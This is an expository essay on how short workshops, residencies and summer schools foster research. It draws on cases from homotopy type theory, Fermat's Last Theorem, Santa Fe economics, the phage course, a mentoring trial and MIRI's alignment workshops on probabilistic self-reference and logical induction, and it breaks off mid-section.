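Type theory is a formal language in which every object belongs to a type, such as the natural numbers. Several proof-checking programs use it. Homotopy type theory treats each type as a space, the objects in it as points, and a proof that two objects are equal as a path between them, so two objects can be equal in more than one way. Its main new principle, the univalence axiom, lets mathematicians treat equivalent types as equal. They already do this informally, although the usual foundations of mathematics don't allow it.

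Vladimir Voevodsky, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS), proposed the axiom after years of work. According to his friend Grayson's *An introduction to univalent foundations for mathematicians* (2017), he began thinking about computer-checked proofs in 2002, had chosen type theory by 2006, and by 2010 had spent three months writing proofs in a program called Coq. IAS's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013) also stresses the importance of Andrew Appel's 2009 course on programming languages at Princeton. The logician Steve Awodey and others had independently found the connection between equality and paths. Voevodsky presented the axiom at Awodey's university, Carnegie Mellon, in 2010, and lectured on his programme at IAS that December.

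Both sides then met at an Oberwolfach mini-workshop from 27 February to 5 March 2011. One purpose was to let Voevodsky, who had been working largely on his own, set out his ideas at length (Awodey, Garner and colleagues, 2011, *The Homotopy Interpretation of Constructive Type Theory*). His lectures took up about half the programme. The 19 participants came from logic, category theory and topology, so the other talks began with two days of introductions to each field. The group drew up a list of eight open questions.

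Two lasting pieces of work began that week. Awodey (2023) recalls in *Homotopy Type Theory* that Andrej Bauer started a shared library of computer-checked proofs. Bauer, Peter Lumsdaine, Michael Shulman and Michael Warren also came up with higher inductive types. Mathematicians define an ordinary inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements; for example, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition of a higher inductive type can also list paths, so a circle can be defined by one point and one path from that point to itself. Higher inductive types gave an answer to one of the eight questions, which was how to define spheres of every dimension in Coq.

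The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that a special programme led to the Jones polynomial. Shulman described the idea and its origin in a blog post, *Homotopy Type Theory, VI* (2011), seven weeks after the meeting. PlanetMath's *Chapter 6 Notes* reproduces notes that name the same four people and add that earlier work had suggested some special cases.

IAS devoted its 2012–13 special year to the subject. Awodey, Voevodsky and Thierry Coquand organised it, and at least eight of the 19 people from Oberwolfach took part. The institute's mathematics faculty choose each year's subject, looking for one that is important and ripe for advancement, according to Town Topics' *Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS' Unique Research Environment* (2026). Voevodsky was on that faculty. Most groups that form at a workshop have no such member, so they would need another route to a longer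 stay.

During the first term, Bauer and three researchers from a French computing institute adapted Coq to the new theory. They had a working version by the end of the term, and other members used it in the second term to check new proofs about spheres. A separate group, led by Peter Aczel, tried to work out how to write type theory in ordinary mathematical English. Shulman (2013) recalls in *The HoTT Book* that this group had some good arguments but needed something to focus on. They started writing up recent results as if they were chapters of a book, and eventually realized they were writing an actual book.

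Bauer writes in *The HoTT book* (Mathematics and Computation, 2013) that two dozen people produced the 600-page book in less than half a year. The official announcement, *The HoTT Book* (Homotopy Type Theory, 2013), gives 500 pages, 40 authors and nine months. The book's preface lists all participants in the special year, but Shulman said on the Category Theory Zulip forum seven years later that the people who wrote large amounts of text would have fitted around one large table.

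Awodey compared the year to living on a spaceship, with daily seminars, meals and walks, and sometimes a table full of people writing together on laptops. Shulman agreed that this helped a great deal, but thought that even a larger group could write such a book online if a few people with a coherent vision edited everything. Some of the book's contents predated the special year. The better argument for a residency is that the tasks depended on each other. The people checking proofs needed the new version of Coq. The people writing the book needed the proofs, because Bauer says the group usually found it easier to formalise the hardest parts first and explain them afterwards.

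Some of the work took much longer. Near the end of the year Guillaume Brunerie, a visiting student, proved that a group describing the three-dimensional sphere is the integers modulo *n*, for some whole number *n*. Topologists had long known by other methods that *n* is 2. In principle a computer could work out *n* from Brunerie's proof, but no program could yet compute with the univalence axiom. In 2014–15 Coquand and his collaborators developed a version of the theory that made this possible. A program based on it followed in 2019, and in 2022 a computer calculated that *n* is 2. One question from Oberwolfach had been whether a computer could always evaluate a number like this.

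Homotopy type theory has done well by the earlier test for conceptual results, since other mathematicians use its definitions and have restated old problems in them. It has not become the usual foundation of mathematics, as Voevodsky hoped it would. Grayson wrote in 2017 that much work remained. The large library of proofs that mathematicians have since built in Lean uses a type theory that is incompatible with univalence.

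### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. It is enough to prove this for *n* = 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd primes *p*. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey pointed out that a solution for a prime *p* would produce a very odd curve:

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *aᵖ*)(*x* + *bᵖ*)

This is an elliptic curve, a kind that number theorists had studied for decades. It crosses the horizontal axis at 0, *aᵖ* and −*bᵖ*. The distances between these points are *aᵖ*, *bᵖ* and *aᵖ* + *bᵖ*, which equals *cᵖ*, so all three are *p*-th powers. Frey suspected that such a curve could not be modular, meaning it could not correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. But many number theorists believed that every elliptic curve was modular. If Frey and they were both right, Fermat's equation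 had no solutions.

Histories usually say that Frey presented this at Oberwolfach in the autumn of 1984. Rognes (2016), in *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I*, also dates the idea to 1984, but Andrew Wiles dated it to 1985 in the paper containing his proof. When a colleague asked Frey years later, he no longer remembered exactly. If the date of such a well-known lecture is uncertain, organisers should not expect to reconstruct an ordinary workshop from memory.

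Frey's argument had a gap. Jean-Pierre Serre stated precisely what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. According to Simon Singh's popular history, Ribet had already proved a special case when he met Barry Mazur for coffee during a large congress in Berkeley. Mazur told him that a small addition to his method would extend the proof to the general case.

When Wiles heard of Ribet's result, he set out to prove that enough elliptic curves were modular. He worked on it at home in Princeton for about seven years and told almost nobody, but he kept his university post and still went to a few conferences. At one in 1991, his former supervisor John Coates told him about a new method by Matthias Flach, which Wiles spent many months extending. He announced the proof in June 1993, in the last of three lectures at a workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute. Later that year Nicholas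 Katz, who was checking the manuscript line by line, asked a question that exposed a serious error in the part that used Flach's method. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor.

The short meetings helped spread the question, supplied a method, and gave Wiles an audience, though the audience did not find the error in his proof. He needed a secure job and years without interruption, but did not need a residency with other people. A committee could not have found him by asking which of Frey's listeners deserved more time, because he began working on the proof two years after the lecture.

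### Economics at the Santa Fe Institute

The Santa Fe Institute deliberately followed a short meeting with a residency. In September 1987 the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist Philip Anderson brought about ten economists together with about ten physicists, biologists and computer scientists for ten days. Citicorp paid for the meeting because its chairman, John Reed, was dissatisfied with existing economic forecasts. A year later the institute opened a resident programme under the economist Brian Arthur, and researchers worked there for weeks or months at a time.

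Arthur and the computer scientist John Holland both attended the 1987 meeting, where Holland described an economy as many agents who keep revising their own rules of behaviour. They and three colleagues later built an artificial stock market on this principle. Prices stayed close to what standard theory predicts when the simulated traders revised their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised them faster. Norman Ehrentreich later argued that a bias in the way the program altered the rules caused some of this behaviour.

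Arthur also invented the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all forecast fewer than 60, all 100 go, and if they all forecast more than 60, nobody goes, so a forecast that everyone shares is always wrong. People therefore have to use different forecasting rules. Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance went up and down but averaged about 60.

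Physicists turned the El Farol problem into a simpler model called the minority game and wrote many papers about it. Economists were less enthusiastic. Steven Durlauf, who had directed the Santa Fe programme, argued in *Complexity and Empirical Economics* (2005) that none of the main kinds of evidence showed convincingly that real economies behave like the complex systems in the models. Simulations of many interacting agents are still a minority method in economics, though Bank of England researchers have used one to study the housing market.

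Arthur circulated his most influential work in 1983, four years before the workshop, so the programme should not get credit for it. That work explains how a market can become locked into an inferior technology that happened to get an early lead. The economist Paul Krugman complained in 1998 that journalists were crediting Arthur with earlier economists' work on the same theme. The residency more plausibly deserves credit for the stock market model, which needed an economist and a computer scientist to work together for a long time.

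### Formats that bring people back

The American Institute of Mathematics builds repeat visits into its SQuaREs (Structured Quartet Research Ensembles). Five people who come for a week three times use 15 person-weeks, about half as many as a week-long workshop for 28. They can do calculations and writing at home, and use each week together for whatever they could not settle by email. This alternation resembles the occasional contact that worked well in the route-finding experiment, although no experiment has tested it on mathematicians. Like Oberwolfach's Research Fellows programme, a SQuaRE suits a team that already has its problem and its members.

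Ecologists have a similar format for larger groups. At a synthesis centre, a working group spends about two years combining existing data and theories instead of collecting new data. Stephanie Hampton and John Parker studied such groups at the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in Santa Barbara. In *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (2011), they report that groups with more face-to-face contact published more papers, and that groups that included one of the centre's resident scientists published even more. Groups drawn from many institutions also published more, although involving many institutions lowers a project's output in most other settings.

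The finding about residents matters most to a funder deciding how to combine formats. One person who lives at the centre can clean the data, make sure the drafts progress and remind the others what they promised to do, while everyone else comes for a few days at a time. But the study was not an experiment, so groups that were going well may have asked for more meetings, and residents may have joined the projects that already looked most promising.

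The National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS) in Tennessee carried out a smaller evaluation. Its working groups usually have 10 to 12 members and meet two to four times over two years, for three to five days each time. In *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities*, Bishop (2013) compared the publications of 46 members of six groups in the two years before they joined with those in 2010 and 2011. They published 276 articles in the first period and 272 in the second. After adjusting for career stage, sex and earlier output, she found no effect on the number of papers, but increases of 40% in the number of co-authors and 45% in the number of institutions they came from. Members did not publish in a wider range of subjects.

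The increase in co-authors is less impressive than it sounds, because if all 12 members of a group sign one joint paper, each can gain up to 11 co-authors from it. There was also no comparison group, and most of the groups were still meeting for at least part of the "after" period. Bishop's interviews with six members whose publishing had changed most are more useful to organisers. The successful groups had split into smaller teams, were welcoming, and had one clear leader who ran the daily work. The least successful group had the wrong members and was disorganised, and neither its leaders nor its members did what they had promised.

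### The problem with success stories

Univalent foundations, Fermat and Santa Fe are famous because they succeeded. Nobody publishes a list of the mini-workshops whose participants later dropped the subject. Active mathematicians also go to several meetings a year, so almost any theorem has a workshop somewhere in its history, and failed projects probably involve just as many workshops.

Organisers' retrospectives don't solve this. IAS publishes ten-year impact statements, and in the one for its 2014–15 special year on the topology of algebraic varieties, a co-organiser lists three subjects that have flourished since. For one of them, she describes discussing a construction with two visitors during the year and completing it with them the year after. For another, she mainly notes that the subject has advanced spectacularly and that a leading figure had been a long-term participant. An evaluator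 can check the events in the first account, but the second would be true of any programme that invited the right person. Neither account lists the year's failed projects.

The cases therefore can't show that a sequence of formats succeeds more often than a single one, so the argument for deciding in stages has to rest on cost. Jones found his polynomial without a planned stay. The cases are better evidence about what happened at particular stages, especially where people wrote it down at the time, as Shulman did.

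Suppose that a long stay costs *S* person-weeks and that a share *q* of groups would make good use of one. A funder who picks groups without any information spends *S*/*q* person-weeks for each useful stay. Now suppose that the funder holds a workshop first, at a cost of *c* per group, and that reviewers then approve a share *s* of the good groups and a share *f* of the others. The cost of each useful stay becomes

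[*c* + *S*(*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)] / *qs*

The figures in this example are invented, except for the size of the workshop. Suppose one group in ten is good, and reviewers approve 60% of the good groups and 20% of the rest. A workshop for 28 people that produces five groups takes 5.6 person-weeks per group.

| Next stage | Cost of the stage (person-weeks) | Cost per useful stay, chosen blind | Cost per useful stay, chosen after a workshop |
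|---|---|---|---|
| Five people for 12 weeks | 60 | 600 | 333 |
| Five people for three separate weeks | 15 | 150 | 153 |

Choosing after a workshop nearly halves the cost of a useful long stay, but it saves nothing on a stay as cheap as a SQuaRE unless the workshop is worth holding for other reasons. If the reviewers do no better than chance, *s* equals *f* and the workshop only adds to the cost. The saving depends on how well they can judge, which is a reason to give them better evidence than enthusiasm on the last day.

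### Choosing which groups get more time

The following procedure takes about three months. It relies on what groups do after they get home, because that is where Bishop's weakest group failed.

1. On the last day, each group writes one page with its question, what each member will do over the next two months, and who will keep the group together. Anyone who worked on the problem can join.
2. For two months the groups work at home and meet by video. The organisers can pay for a short visit if a group asks, but nothing more.
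3. Each group that wants to continue then sends two pages on what it did, where it is stuck, and what it would do with a week or a month together. If members missed their own targets, the organisers ask why. Someone with a heavy teaching load may have done nothing because they need the time that the funder could buy.
4. One organiser and two specialists who did not attend read the proposals. They set aside groups that have lost interest and groups that will obviously finish without help, then ask whether the others' difficulty is one that time together would solve.
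5. The funder offers the cheapest step that fits the difficulty.

| What is holding the group up | Next step |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the group probably has the missing piece | a visit of a few days |
| A small team has to agree on definitions, then work separately | a week together each year, as in a SQuaRE |
| Somebody has to prepare data, tools or drafts between meetings | a working group with one resident member |
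| Several teams need each other's definitions or tools | a special programme |
| One person has a long proof to work through | release from teaching at home |

6. If there are more suitable groups than places, the funder supports the clearly strongest ones, draws lots among the rest, and follows the losers as carefully as the winners. If each workshop has two borderline groups and money for one, ten workshops give ten funded and ten unfunded groups. That is enough to detect a very large difference, such as 80% of funded groups still working together after two years against 20% of the others, but not a modest one.
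7. After each stay, the same readers look at the group again. A group that has solved its problem or given up on it should be able to say so without having to return the money, since otherwise it will find a reason to continue.

The organisers should also reserve some money for people who turn up later, since Wiles would have missed the two-month deadline by more than a year.

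## Training people who are new to a field

Wiles and the members of a SQuaRE were already specialists when they started. A field with too few specialists has to train some first. The usual short format for this is the summer school, a course for newcomers that lasts one to several weeks and mainly produces new researchers.

A school first has to introduce pupils to the open problems, since textbooks mostly teach what is already settled. Then it has to give each pupil a first project small enough to finish, or to fail at, before the course ends. The project also gives pupils peers they have seen at work and can write to when they get stuck at home. The order probably matters, because pupils who choose a project before they know the open problems tend to fall back on questions from their old field, and pupils who socialize without working together mostly end up as acquaintances.

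### Free choice at the Santa Fe summer school

Students at the Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School choose their own projects. In most years 40 to 80 people attend, and each joins at least one project, which ends in a talk and a paper. Some bring data from their own research, and others get ideas from the lectures. In 2019, some projects began in the first week, when students wrote ideas on a whiteboard and signed up for the ones they liked.

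In *A breeding pool of ideas* (2021), Brown, Murray and three other alumni studied how these groups formed. They used the public web pages where each year's participants described themselves and their projects. The data covered 823 participants and 322 projects from 2005 to 2019, excluding 2011 because its records were poor. The most common group size was four, and only 17 projects had a single member.

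To measure how mixed a participant's partners were, the alumni squared each discipline's share of those partners and added up the squares. Someone who worked with two physicists, a biologist and an economist scores 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375, while someone who worked with four physicists scores 1. They did the same for gender, career stage, country of study and university prestige. Then they kept each year's network of projects fixed, shuffled the participants 500 times, and checked whether the real average differed clearly from the shuffled averages.

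The real groups looked much like the shuffled ones in everything except discipline. In seven of the years, people's partners came from noticeably less varied disciplines than chance would produce. Mathematicians and statisticians teamed up with each other 1.56 times as often as expected, and engineers 1.22 times as often. Even so, groups of two or more typically included at least two disciplines.

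The topics were more lopsided than the groups. Social scientists and physical scientists each made up 17% of participants, but 35% of projects were on social science and only 3% were on physical science. Those 11 physical science projects had about 50 places between them, so at least 85 or so of the 136 physical scientists must have spent the month entirely on other subjects. Brown and colleagues suggest that people may already know more about human behaviour, or that advanced technical concepts put outsiders off. Organisers of a school in a mathematical subject should be wary of free choice, which may draw pupils to the problems that are easiest to talk about. A list of starter problems, each with someone on hand who understands it, would help.

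Brown and colleagues write that many collaborations continue after the month, but they did not follow up on the projects, so their study doesn't show how many led to papers or lasting ties. The web pages may list who signed up for a project rather than who finished it, which would make the groups look more mixed than they became. The study had no comparison group, and the school attracts people who already want to work across disciplines and whose universities can usually pay the fee.

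### The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor

The strongest historical example of a short course helping to found a field comes from molecular biology. The physicist Max Delbrück started the course in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 defined the field as describing living cells "in chemical and physical terms" and thought it rested largely on physics, chemistry and mathematics.

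Delbrück worked on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. One phage gets into a bacterium, and about half an hour later some 200 come out, so phages seemed a simple way to find out what a gene is and how it copies itself. The experiments were also simple. A researcher spreads bacteria and a diluted sample of phages on a plate, and by the next morning each phage has made a visible hole in the layer of bacteria. If a tenth of a millilitre of a sample diluted a million times leaves 50 holes, the original held 500 million phages per millilitre. According to *Beginnings*, a history of molecular biology's early years, Delbrück saw that the field needed recruits quickly, and he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria set up the course to attract them.

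The course lasted about three weeks and ran for 26 summers. The memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describes an admission test for the first course, which checked "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers" and some calculus. Pupils ranged from young postdocs to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, who came in 1947. The physicist Seymour Benzer came in 1948 and later used a phage to map the inside of a single gene.

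Former pupils also recruited new ones. The biologist Karl Gordon Lark (2015) recalls having lunch with Szilard, who decided that Lark's education lacked focus and told him to spend the summer on either the phage course or a microbiology course in California.

More than 400 people took the course over the years. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten times it ran, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Nearly one in four is a high rate, but not all of it can be credited to the course, because Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944), which drew on Delbrück's earlier work, had already made many physicists curious about biology. The memoir says only that the course must at least have confirmed these people's interest.

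Pupils also went home to a field that had other things a new subject needs.

Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück then negotiated the "phage treaty", under which everyone concentrated on seven phages and one strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The nearest equivalent for conceptual work is probably an agreed set of definitions and test problems.

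**Mentors and jobs.** Delbrück ran a phage laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, where Benzer worked for a time. Renato Dulbecco also worked there, and used a $225,000 gift to the institute to develop a way of counting animal viruses. Alfred Hershey, another leader of the group, got a research post at Cold Spring Harbor in 1950. James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, learned phage research as Luria's student. Researchers also moved between California and the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

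**Regular meetings.** Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people. The meetings took place at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1950 until 1981, and hundreds of people came.

Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, thinks the courses had a greater effect because their published laboratory manuals let people use the methods without attending.

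The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group in the 1960s and later developed a general account of how new specialties grow. According to the summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a coherent group at one institution trains students, the students succeed in their own right, and the group then spreads to other places. This depends on the group having a research programme, and most groups fail. An organiser who copies the course without the programme should therefore expect a much lower rate than one in four.

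### Two days that mattered for years

A randomised trial offers better evidence that a short event can change careers, though its participants already worked in their field. The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women set up the CeMENT workshops for women in junior academic posts because women in economics were much less likely than men to get tenure, a permanent post. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported the trial's interim results.

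Each workshop lasted two days. Participants met in groups of four or five with one or two senior women from the same research area, and each group spent about an hour on each participant's draft paper or grant proposal. Panels of the senior women also discussed publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and family life.

More than 80 people applied for each workshop. The organisers sorted the eligible applicants by research area and drew lots within each area, taking about five people out of every eight. Across the workshops of 2004, 2006 and 2008, they assigned 126 women to attend and 91 to the comparison group. They told everyone that the choice was random, so the women who weren't selected had no reason to think it reflected the quality of their work.

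By chance, every applicant from a top-ten department in 2006 won a place. Before the workshops, 11% of the women who won places had published in one of the four leading journals, compared with 2% of those who did not. The estimates below adjust for this imbalance.

| Years since workshop | Women followed | Extra publications | Extra chance of a paper in a leading journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 0.5 | 2 percentage points |
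| 3 | 145 | 1.6 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 79 | 2.7 | 20 percentage points |

The one-year differences could easily be chance, so an evaluator who stopped after one year would have concluded that the workshop did nothing. The five-year figures come only from the 2004 workshop and are imprecise, with a 95% range for extra publications from just below zero to about 5.5. The effect on grants was no longer significant after the adjustment. But the differences grew steadily over time, as one would expect given how long economics papers take to publish.

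In 2010 it was too early to judge the effect on tenure. The same four economists, Donna Ginther, Janet Currie, Francine Blau and Rachel Croson, published a longer follow-up in 2020. Women who attended were more likely to have stayed in academia, and more likely to have tenure at a university ranked among the world's top 30 or 50 in economics.

Timing is one likely reason that two days could matter for so long. The women were on average three years past their doctorates, so they learned what a tenure committee looks for while they could still change what they worked on. One good decision about which paper to finish, or which journal to try first, can affect several years of work. Many former participants also told the organisers that they had stayed in touch and relied on each other for support. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show whether the advice, the comments on drafts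 or the friendships helped most.

The result may not apply to people who are new to a field. The women in the trial already had doctorates, and most had jobs that paid them to do research. They lacked advice and contacts, which a mentor can provide in a weekend. A newcomer may also lack basic knowledge and a salary, and a young field may have no established journals or tenure rules to give advice about.

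### What short courses fail to teach

The evidence on beginners is less encouraging. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 new life sciences PhD students at 53 American universities. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer programme of four to eight weeks, around the start or end of their first year. Two experts scored the research skills shown in each student's writing without knowing whose it was, and the researchers also tracked publications and the students' sense of belonging to their field.

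Over two years, Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had attended an intensive course and students who hadn't, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, only two comparisons reached the usual 5% level, and both favoured the students who hadn't attended. Feldon and colleagues think the problem is cramming. People learn more when they spread practice over months, although they tend to feel that an intensive course taught them more.

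Karen Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied to the study on behalf of the organisers of short computing courses. She agreed that a longer course is better where one is available, but pointed out that the study's 48 students had attended programmes with different aims. Averaging their results would hide the gains from a programme that taught writing well if the others taught statistics. Every student also later received doctoral training, which probably covered much of the same material.

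The sample was also small, with 48 people in one group and 246 in the other. At that size, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, and with 115 comparisons the difference would have to be larger. The study is therefore evidence against large effects, but it could easily have missed modest ones.

Word's other argument matters more for a young field. Few people can teach a new subject, and they are too scattered to offer a semester's course at every university, so without a short course there is often no course. This was true of phage research in 1945. Organisers can reduce the cramming by sending out the reading and exercises a month or two ahead, holding a weekly video call, and keeping the time together for problems and projects.

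### After the last day

Pupils go home to supervisors and colleagues who mostly work on something else, so a school that wants them to stay in the field has to plan the following year before it starts. Every pupil should leave with the name of a specialist who has agreed to answer questions, and with a date two or three months away for finishing or dropping the project. Judging by the CeMENT groups, a school probably needs one specialist for every four or five pupils.

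A second meeting helps too, partly because it shows organisers who is still interested and whom to support further. *Toward community standards and software for whole-cell modeling* describes a five-day school in Rostock in March 2015 on simulating an entire cell. The organisers picked 43 participants from 118 applicants, who worked in groups to translate an existing model of a bacterium into a shared format. Seven months later, 15 of the original participants and six new people met for two days in Utah, a fair turnout for a meeting on another continent.

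Newcomers most need somewhere to go after the school, such as a doctoral place, a job in a specialist's group or, in alignment research, a fellowship. If a school trains 40 people a year and the field can take on five, most of the others will leave the field, however much they enjoyed the school. Organisers should count the openings before they decide how many people to admit, and ask the people who control those openings to teach at the school, so that teachers and students can see whether they would work well together.

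Organisers also need to find out who stays in the field. A school with as many applicants as the one in Rostock could fill half of its places with the strongest candidates and draw lots for the rest. If the lottery admitted 20 applicants and turned away 20 each year, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share still working in the field would take about four years of entrants. The organisers would then have to wait until the last group reached at least its third year, since CeMENT's effect hardly showed after one year.

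## Organising meetings on conceptual alignment problems

A school can teach a field's open problems only if somebody has already stated them clearly, and in parts of alignment research nobody has. For example, many people think an AI system should have accurate beliefs about its own reasoning, but it is hard to define this without running into a contradiction. The problem is conceptual, because no experiment can settle it until somebody finds a workable definition.

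The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, held more than two dozen workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, many of them on conceptual alignment problems. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the topics and, for most workshops, the participants. Together with participants' accounts, it shows fairly well what happened during and between the meetings.

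### Why a language cannot define its own truth

An AI system that rewrites its own code, or builds a successor, needs a reason to trust the new version. The obvious reason would be a proof that everything the new version proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a mathematical theory can give such a proof only for weaker theories, so each version would have to use a weaker theory than the one before. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and they tried to get round it by letting a system reason about the truth of its own statements.

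Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that, in ordinary logic, a reasonably expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Suppose it had a predicate True, where True('S') holds exactly when the sentence S does. One could then write a sentence G that is equivalent to "not True('G')". True('G') would hold exactly when G does, and G would hold exactly when True('G') does not, which is a contradiction.

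Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a second, richer language, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. The draft paper quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) argues that the second approach leaves many useful sentences undefined, not only the paradoxical ones. Its solution, which came out of the first workshop, is to replace truth with probability. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the argument step by step.

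Let *P* assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention *P*. To be coherent, *P* must give 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction, and for any two sentences it must satisfy

*P*(φ) = *P*(φ and ψ) + *P*(φ and not ψ)

Ideally, *P* would also describe its own values exactly. For all fractions *a* and *b*, we would want

*a* < *P*(φ) < *b* if and only if *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1

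No coherent *P* can do this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "*P*(G) < 1". If *P*(G) is below 1, the rule gives probability 1 to "*P*(G) < 1", which is equivalent to G, so *P*(G) is 1. If *P*(G) is 1, then "*P*(G) < 1" has probability 1, and the rule read from right to left puts *P*(G) below 1.

The workshop's solution keeps only the left-to-right half:

if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1

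Now take a sentence G that is equivalent to "*P*(G) < 0.3" and try some values.

- If *P*(G) were 0.5, the rule would give probability 1 to "*P*(G) > 0.3". G would then have probability 0, not 0.5.
- If *P*(G) were 0.1, the rule would give probability 1 to "*P*(G) < 0.3", and G would have probability 1.
- If *P*(G) is exactly 0.3, the rule gives probability 1 to "*P*(G) is between 0.299 and 0.301", and to every narrower interval around 0.3. It does not settle whether *P*(G) is below 0.3, so that statement can itself have probability 0.3, and there is no contradiction.

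A system like this can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. The proof that such a *P* exists pairs each coherent function with the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to the correct statements about the first function's values. A fixed-point theorem from topology then guarantees that some function belongs to the set paired with it.

The result has two weaknesses. The proof shows that *P* exists but not how to compute it, and *P* cannot assign probability 1 to the general claim that it obeys the rule. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later proved a stronger limit of the same kind.

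### Four people for eight days

The first workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, met Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google.

Christiano came to the workshop with the central idea, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) acknowledges. By the participants' account, he already meant to use a fixed-point theorem, and the group spent the week showing that one version after another failed. They reached a version that seemed to work a day after the workshop was due to end. The week mainly gave Christiano three people who understood the problem well enough to find the flaw in each attempt, and time to try again the next morning.

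They had not finished a paper or solved the problem they started from. MIRI said soon afterwards that the method might get round Löb's theorem but that nobody had yet explored this. The first draft came out in March 2013, four months after the meeting. Within days a reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial, because a missing symbol limited it to sentences that don't mention *P*. The proof covered the harder case. Another reader suggested a cleaner argument for one step, and Christiano adopted it. By posting the draft online, the group got a second round of criticism with little extra effort.

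### A year of repeated meetings

MIRI held five more workshops on the same set of problems in 2013, each lasting a week or more. For the three weeks in April, it planned to have twelve people for nine days, then only the original four for the remaining thirteen. Participants found a better version of the probability rule that month and improved earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire on programs that can cooperate after reading each other's code. In July, eight people proved that if a method of assigning probabilities learns every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", it can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complicated form.

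The sixth workshop, on 14–20 December 2013, had 13 participants. The organisers were unhappy with how long earlier results had taken to appear, even as drafts. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, they set aside time during the meeting and in the days after it to write up results quickly and roughly. In that time, five people wrote seven short reports, three of them by Benja Fallenstein.

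Fallenstein's report on the Löbian obstacle describes an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, so a chain of successors, each weaker than the last, need not end. In another report, Jeremy Hahn criticised Abram Demski's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A simplified version of the method goes through statements one by one, tends to take the simplest first, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether each is true unless earlier answers settle it. If all we know about ten similar statements is that exactly nine are true, each should get a probability of 0.9, but the method gives the first one 0.5.

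MIRI says that several of the seven results built on the July and November workshops, and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others did between meetings. The December week therefore looks productive partly because people wrote up earlier work then. Writing quickly also had a drawback. When readers questioned an example in Hahn's report, he replied that he had written it in a rush and that it might well contain mistakes.

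The same few people returned every couple of months, so the 2013 meetings were closer to a working group than to a series of separate workshops. They also brought people into the field. At least eight people on MIRI's list first appear with another employer or university and later as MIRI researchers. Nate Soares came from Google in December 2013 and was running MIRI by 2016. The selection effect is strong here, since MIRI invited people who already cared about its problems.

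The later workshops were shorter. In 2015 MIRI held six introductory three-day workshops with about ten people each. It reported that projects began at these workshops and were mostly discussed in blog posts.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of this period took much longer than a week. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how someone should assign probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't had time to check, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Ordinary probability theory can't help, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the claim about π is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

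Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. Their criterion is roughly that no trader should be able to make unlimited profits by using an efficiently computable strategy while risking only a limited amount.

- A program outputs a single number, and the market prices both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 70 cents. A trader sells one share of each for $1.40 and later pays out at most $1. If the market kept making this mistake with new programs, the profits would grow without limit.
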